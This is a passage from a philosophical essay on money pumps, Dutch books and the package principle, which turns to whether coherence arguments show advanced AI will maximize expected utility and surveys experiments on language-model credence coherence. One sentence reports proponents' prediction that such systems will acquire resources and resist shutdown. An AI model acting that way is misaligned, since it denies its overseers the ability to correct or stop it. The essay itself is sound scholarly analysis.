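The man in the table would keep A for free if he refused all three offers. McClennen argues in *Rethinking rational cooperation* that the standard model of expected-utility reasoning should allow for people's capacity to coordinate with their future selves and follow plans they have deliberately adopted. He calls this resolute choice. A resolute man would refuse C and then B, although he would have accepted both without a plan.

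At the third offer the man prefers B to A, so he needs a reason to keep to his plan and refuse. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) presents McClennen's answer as a reasonable compromise between earlier and later selves, from which all of them gain. The later self gains something because the man would have paid $1 at the start if he could not trust himself to refuse. Even at the third offer, then, he is better off for being the kind of person who keeps to plans.

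Gustafsson objects that this reason no longer applies once the man receives the third offer. The alternative to keeping A is then B, which he prefers, rather than A minus $1. If he keeps A, he acts against his preference at that point. This is a serious problem, although the objection will not persuade someone who thinks that having adopted a good plan is itself a reason to follow it.

The man might instead change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that B and C no longer tempt him. But then he has given up his cyclic preferences, as proponents of the money-pump argument say he should. He might also make it impossible to depart from the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. But the original problem did not include this option, and proponents can run the argument again with a price on the option high enough to make it unattractive.

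A subtler defence describes his options more finely. He may prefer A at a cost of $1 to C, but prefer C to "A at a cost of $1 when I could have kept it for free". He would then refuse the first offer, take C at the second, and never pay for what he already had. Gustafsson replies that if descriptions can be as fine as one likes, no sequence of choices violates an axiom. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. The man knows that he will not keep A for free whatever he does now, so losing that option should count for no more than money already spent.

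### Risks already borne

The best case for letting the past matter involves chance. Machina (1989) holds in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has failed to materialize. In his example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. It would seem perverse to call the mother irrational on the grounds that Benjamin's chance has gone.

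Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she breaks separability. She cares whether Abigail gets the treat fairly, and getting it fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. The toss matters because it helps make the outcome fair or unfair.

This reply saves the principle, but it depends heavily on what belongs in the description of an outcome. Gustafsson includes fairness to a child but not resentment at having paid a trader. He accepts that this judgment about which concerns are reasonable departs from a purely formal theory of choice. The judgment is plausible in these two cases but harder to apply to someone who cares about the riskiness of a prospect as a whole. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends such people by arguing that their attitudes to uncertain prospects may be part of what they want. If so, ending up with less by some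 other measure does not show that they have chosen badly.

Machina's example and that defence offer little help to the man with cyclic preferences. His A, B and C are all certainties, so he has borne no risk that could explain why he should refuse B. The example and the defence are more relevant to the money pump for Independence, which concerns mixtures of prospects.

### Which argument is more exposed?

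The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that a persistent trader can take money from someone with cyclic preferences. He regards the payments as a tax on having such preferences, but denies that they show the person is irrational. The person never chooses a dominated option at any stage, because keeping A for free requires three refusals at three different times, and no single choice secures them all.

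Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, answers with a modified case in which the man could settle all three responses at the start but still takes the offers one at a time. The better course is then available to him, just as refusing the whole set is available to someone facing a Dutch book. Levi replied that the man's fault would then be ignoring an available option, whatever his preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too demanding, since people nearly always fail to consider some options.

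He accepts Schick's point that the values of bets need not add up, and he does not claim that exploitation proves a set of preferences irrational. He concludes only that people who want to decide matters one at a time have a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences. Someone who could choose a whole course of action at once might be able to keep such preferences safely, if they had some way of choosing among A, B and C together.

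Armendt remarks that Schick's objection fits money pumps better than Dutch books. The Dutch book argument concerns the credences someone holds at one time, so it doesn't matter that making one bet may change his view of the next. A money pump takes time, and the agent can revalue each trade after making the previous one. Rabinowicz, by contrast, finds arguments about successive offers more compelling. Anyone can consider three simultaneous bets together, and would have to restrict their attention artificially not to, whereas people often find it hard or impossible to control their future choices.

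Armendt's remark applies well to Schick's original pump, in which the man has already made two trades when he considers the third. It does not apply to the pump in which the payment comes first, where he makes only the first trade.

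## Does the objection weaken the case that capable AI agents maximize expected utility?

Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety use them to predict behaviour. Bales examines an argument of this kind that Stephen Omohundro first sketched in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed. It has two main premises:

- An agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory is exploitable, meaning that some money pump would work against it.
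- Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI whose cognitive abilities at least match those of humans, will not be exploitable. Developers will work hard to make it competent, and being exploitable gets in the way of competence.

If both premises are true, such systems will satisfy all four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences.
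- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing in a common third prospect changes no preference.

A representation theorem then implies that the systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility, whatever their internal workings. Proponents often go on to predict that the systems will acquire resources and resist shutdown.

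### Where the package principle enters

The package principle can support only the first premise. Money pumps in which the payment comes first don't need it, but Dutch books do. Dutch books matter here because Bales's axioms concern prospects whose probabilities are the agent's credences. Bales assumes that an AI has such credences, so any argument for that assumption has to come from another source.

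In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky constructs Dutch books against a market-maker who promises to buy or sell any number of tickets at posted prices. As with Skyrms's bookie, additivity follows from this promise. Yudkowsky concedes that newcomers would find several assumptions questionable, such as equal prices for buying and selling, but he does not list additivity among them.

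He also gives an argument that uses a single trade. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. He is offered a trade of one apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. He values this at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, and accepts. The argument doesn't involve a package of trades, but the agent goes wrong only if he values heads and tails separately. If he first notices that he will get 0.8 apples either way, he will refuse. An agent could avoid Pettigrew's dominated options in the same way.

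Yudkowsky does not raise Schick's objection in that essay, and the main critics of the coherence argument rely on other objections. Schick's objection is still relevant, because an AI that keeps track of everything it holds might avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility.

### An agent that judges its bets together

Suppose an AI agent has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. It values every dollar equally, but it gives extra weight to the chance of a good outcome. It values a prospect with two possible payoffs at the lower payoff plus r(p) times the difference between them, where p is its credence in getting the higher payoff and r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². An expected-utility maximizer would use p instead of r(p).

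Since r(1/2) = 0.75, a $1 bet on heads is worth 75 cents to this agent, and so is a $1 bet on tails. A bookie offers each for 74 cents. If the agent judges each bet as though it held nothing else, it buys both. It pays $1.48 for bets that together are certain to return $1, so it loses 48 cents. The loss can't be due to incoherent credences, because the agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

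If the agent values its whole holding, it buys only one of the bets. After it pays 74 cents for the bet on heads, its position is worth 1 cent. Buying the bet on tails as well would guarantee a loss of 48 cents. In Schick's notation, v(tails/heads) is $1 − $0.75, so the second bet is worth only 25 cents to the agent, and it declines to pay 74. It avoids the loss without changing its credences or its attitude to risk.

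It still doesn't maximize expected utility, as four prospects show:

| Prospect | Weight on the prize | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $95 for certain | 1 | $95.00 |
| 90% chance of $100 | 0.99 | $99.00 |
| 50% chance of $95 | 0.75 | $71.25 |
| 45% chance of $100 | 0.6975 | $69.75 |

The agent prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a certain $95. But if it must first win a fair coin toss to get either option, it prefers the resulting 50% chance of $95 to the 45% chance of $100. These preferences violate Independence, and no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts can account for both by expected utility.

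Yudkowsky describes a money pump for people with the opposite pattern, which is easy to adapt. The agent gets nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether the agent gets $95 (position A) or a 90% chance of $100 (position B). The switch starts at B. Before the toss, the agent prefers A, so it pays a cent to move the switch to A. If the coin lands tails, the agent then prefers B and pays another cent to move the switch back. It would have done better in every case by leaving the switch alone.

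An agent with foresight would expect the second payment and refuse to make the first. But foresight doesn't protect the agent if the payment comes first, as with cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent can choose freely between A and B after tails, but can also pay $1 before the toss to commit itself to A. It knows that without a commitment it would pick B, so it values refusing at $69.75. Paying gives it an even chance of gaining $94 or losing $1, which it values at $70.25. It therefore pays, although it could have had A for nothing by choosing A after the toss.

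Considering everything it holds together does not help the agent here, because it makes only one payment and each value being compared already includes everything it might end up with. To keep its dollar, the agent would need a defence of resolute choice or a reason to reject decision-tree separability, and Schick's objection provides neither.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows what the coherence argument needs, which is that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known representation theorem, shows that an agent is representable in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms. Neither this theorem nor Savage's is about dominated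 strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley argues that Dutch books constrain credences, not preferences. The agent with the risk weighting illustrates this, since its credences are coherent but its preferences violate Independence. Thornley accepts that incoherent credences expose an agent to a sure loss, but Schick denies even that unless the values of the bets are independent.

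That leaves money pumps, which Thornley describes as arguments with substantive assumptions, not theorems. He concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar, so its lack of preference isn't indifference. The agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. It would then have lost a dollar without ever acting against its preferences in a swap.

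The agent can protect itself by following a rule that it never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

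The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past, so it conflicts with separability. But the agent gives up less by following it than a man with cyclic preferences gives up by choosing resolutely, because he has to refuse something he wants more. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they may not work against agents with incomplete preferences. The agent with the risk weighting cannot use this defence, because it can put a number on every prospect and can therefore compare any two.

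Some readers replied that the missing result follows trivially from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* tests a precise version of this claim for games with a series of turns. It conjectures that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. This holds for games with a single turn, but the post gives a counterexample for longer ones. A player can pass, or can name a whole number and win unless it matches a hidden number. Passing is not dominated, since any number might turn out to be the hidden one. But passing never maximizes expected utility, because with infinitely many numbers, some must be so improbable that naming one of them has a higher expected utility, whatever the stakes.

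This supports Thornley, but only for games without a fixed limit on their length. The post does not settle whether the conjecture also holds for games with a limit, which are more realistic.

Other replies concern Thornley's rule. A commenter on the same post argues that a clever opponent could exploit this stubbornness, and that the agent may miss opportunities, like someone who rejects a first suitor and then has to reject all the less attractive ones who follow. The post's author thinks the rule works in games where the player can always keep what it has, but that most games are not like that. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, although he does not develop the point. Thornley's rule still seems to protect an agent from being pumped, but an agent that followed it might not do well in other respects.

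### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales rejects both premises of the coherence argument. He argues against the first by pointing out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would choose B over any gamble on A that carried the slightest risk of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and also to avoid a 0.01% risk. The agent isn't certain to lose anything by paying, though it may look foolish, because the penny buys a lower risk.

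An AI might have preferences that violate continuity for understandable reasons. Bales imagines one that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and so would pay to reduce any chance of it. He thinks a defender could still adopt continuity as a simplifying assumption, but then the threat of exploitation no longer supports all four axioms.

Bales argues against the second premise by comparing what an agent gains from satisfying the axioms with what it gives up. An exploitable agent loses nothing unless someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do so. Satisfying the axioms would not protect it against fraud, threats or a trader who understands the market better. The agent could instead put that effort into improving other abilities, and acting as if it maximized expected utility over a detailed picture of the world may be computationally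 intractable. Bales notes that company boards survive in a highly competitive commercial environment even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

Schick's objection adds to this case. If developers or markets eliminate systems that suffer sure losses, they do not necessarily select for coherent credences, because a system with incoherent credences could avoid such losses by checking each new bet against all the bets it already holds. That check may also take less computation than making thousands of credences coherent, at least while the system holds few bets.

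Katja Grace draws a weaker conclusion in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She thinks coherence arguments point to some pressure toward coherence in advanced AI, but do not show that it must be coherent. The pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the incoherence and alter its own preferences, and if the realistic chance of loss is large enough to bother about.

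The agent must also respond to the possible loss by becoming more coherent. Grace mentions that it might instead infer that losing the money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good. It would then be applying the package principle to itself. Schick's agent reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the badness of the total and lowering the value of an exchange. Either response removes the conflict without making the agent an expected-utility maximizer.

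Grace allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Bales similarly holds that the risk of exploitation pushes AI closer to expected-utility maximization, mainly in situations that the AI is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious danger. This modest claim survives the package principle objection better than the original argument does, because it never required that only one kind of agent can avoid sure losses.

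### What language models do

Recent experiments measure how incoherent current systems are. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes scoring a model by the largest profit per unit of total stake that a bettor could guarantee at the model's stated probabilities. If the model's credences in h, k and "h or k" are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the bettor puts a third of the stake on each bet and guarantees a profit of a third of 0.20, or about 0.067.

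The score relies on the package principle when it is used to forecast what the model would lose, because the forecast assumes that the model would take every bet in the set. It can measure inconsistency without the principle, because it equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows. In the example, lowering both credences of 0.4 by 0.067 and raising the 0.6 by the same amount makes all three coherent.

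Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. They asked each question in a fresh session, with no access to the other answers. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, raised the profit for GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers asked that model all 14 questions in a single query, the profit fell almost to zero.

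Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, their answers were open to a Dutch book in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, studied much smaller models and found them close to coherent within one question format. But a bettor who compared answers across formats, or answers to a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit of stake.

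Given these results, Schick's objection matters little in practice. His remedy requires an agent to take account of the bets it already holds. A model that answers in separate sessions can't do this for bets it made in other sessions, so it has to value each bet as though it were the only one. A company that let such a model trade through many sessions without a shared record could lose money, even though the package principle is false as a general claim about rational agents. Within a single conversation, where a model could take account of its other bets, the stronger models are already mostly coherent.

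However, none of these three experiments offered the models bets they could refuse, and stated probabilities are an uncertain guide to choices. Andrews reports that Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated beliefs do not fully explain their decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to a betting test. It checks whether models accept contracts exactly when their own estimate of success is above some threshold. The analysis treats contracts offered at different levels of wealth separately. This allows for one way the value of a bet can depend on what the agent already has.

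The evidence on preferences is mixed. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed money pumps as well as Dutch books against language models. He also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who tested models against the four axioms and found widespread violations, but fewer when models did more reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms, though later stress tests by another group found substantial incoherence.

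Some evidence supports Grace's idea of a pressure towards coherence, but the pressure need not come from exploitation. Paleka and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of logically related forecasts and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that use extended reasoning. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) then reduced such inconsistencies by rewarding a model for forecasting outcomes well, without rewarding consistency. Training for accuracy can evidently make credences more coherent.

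Whether models judge bets singly or together is a separate empirical question, and people often judge them singly. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment by Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) in which people chose between gambles A and B and between C and D. Many made the dominated choice of A and D, which look attractive separately, even though B and C together give a better distribution of total income. A bookie relying on the package principle would hope for such choices.

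Andrews describes a test for AI that doesn't rely on the package principle. A model divides a budget among claims that each pay out in a different state of the world, and the researcher checks whether its choices at various prices fit a single set of credences and utilities. The model chooses a whole portfolio at once, so nobody has to add up the values of separate bets. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on language models. A simpler experiment would offer a model the three bets on h, k and "h or k" one at a time, then all three as a set.
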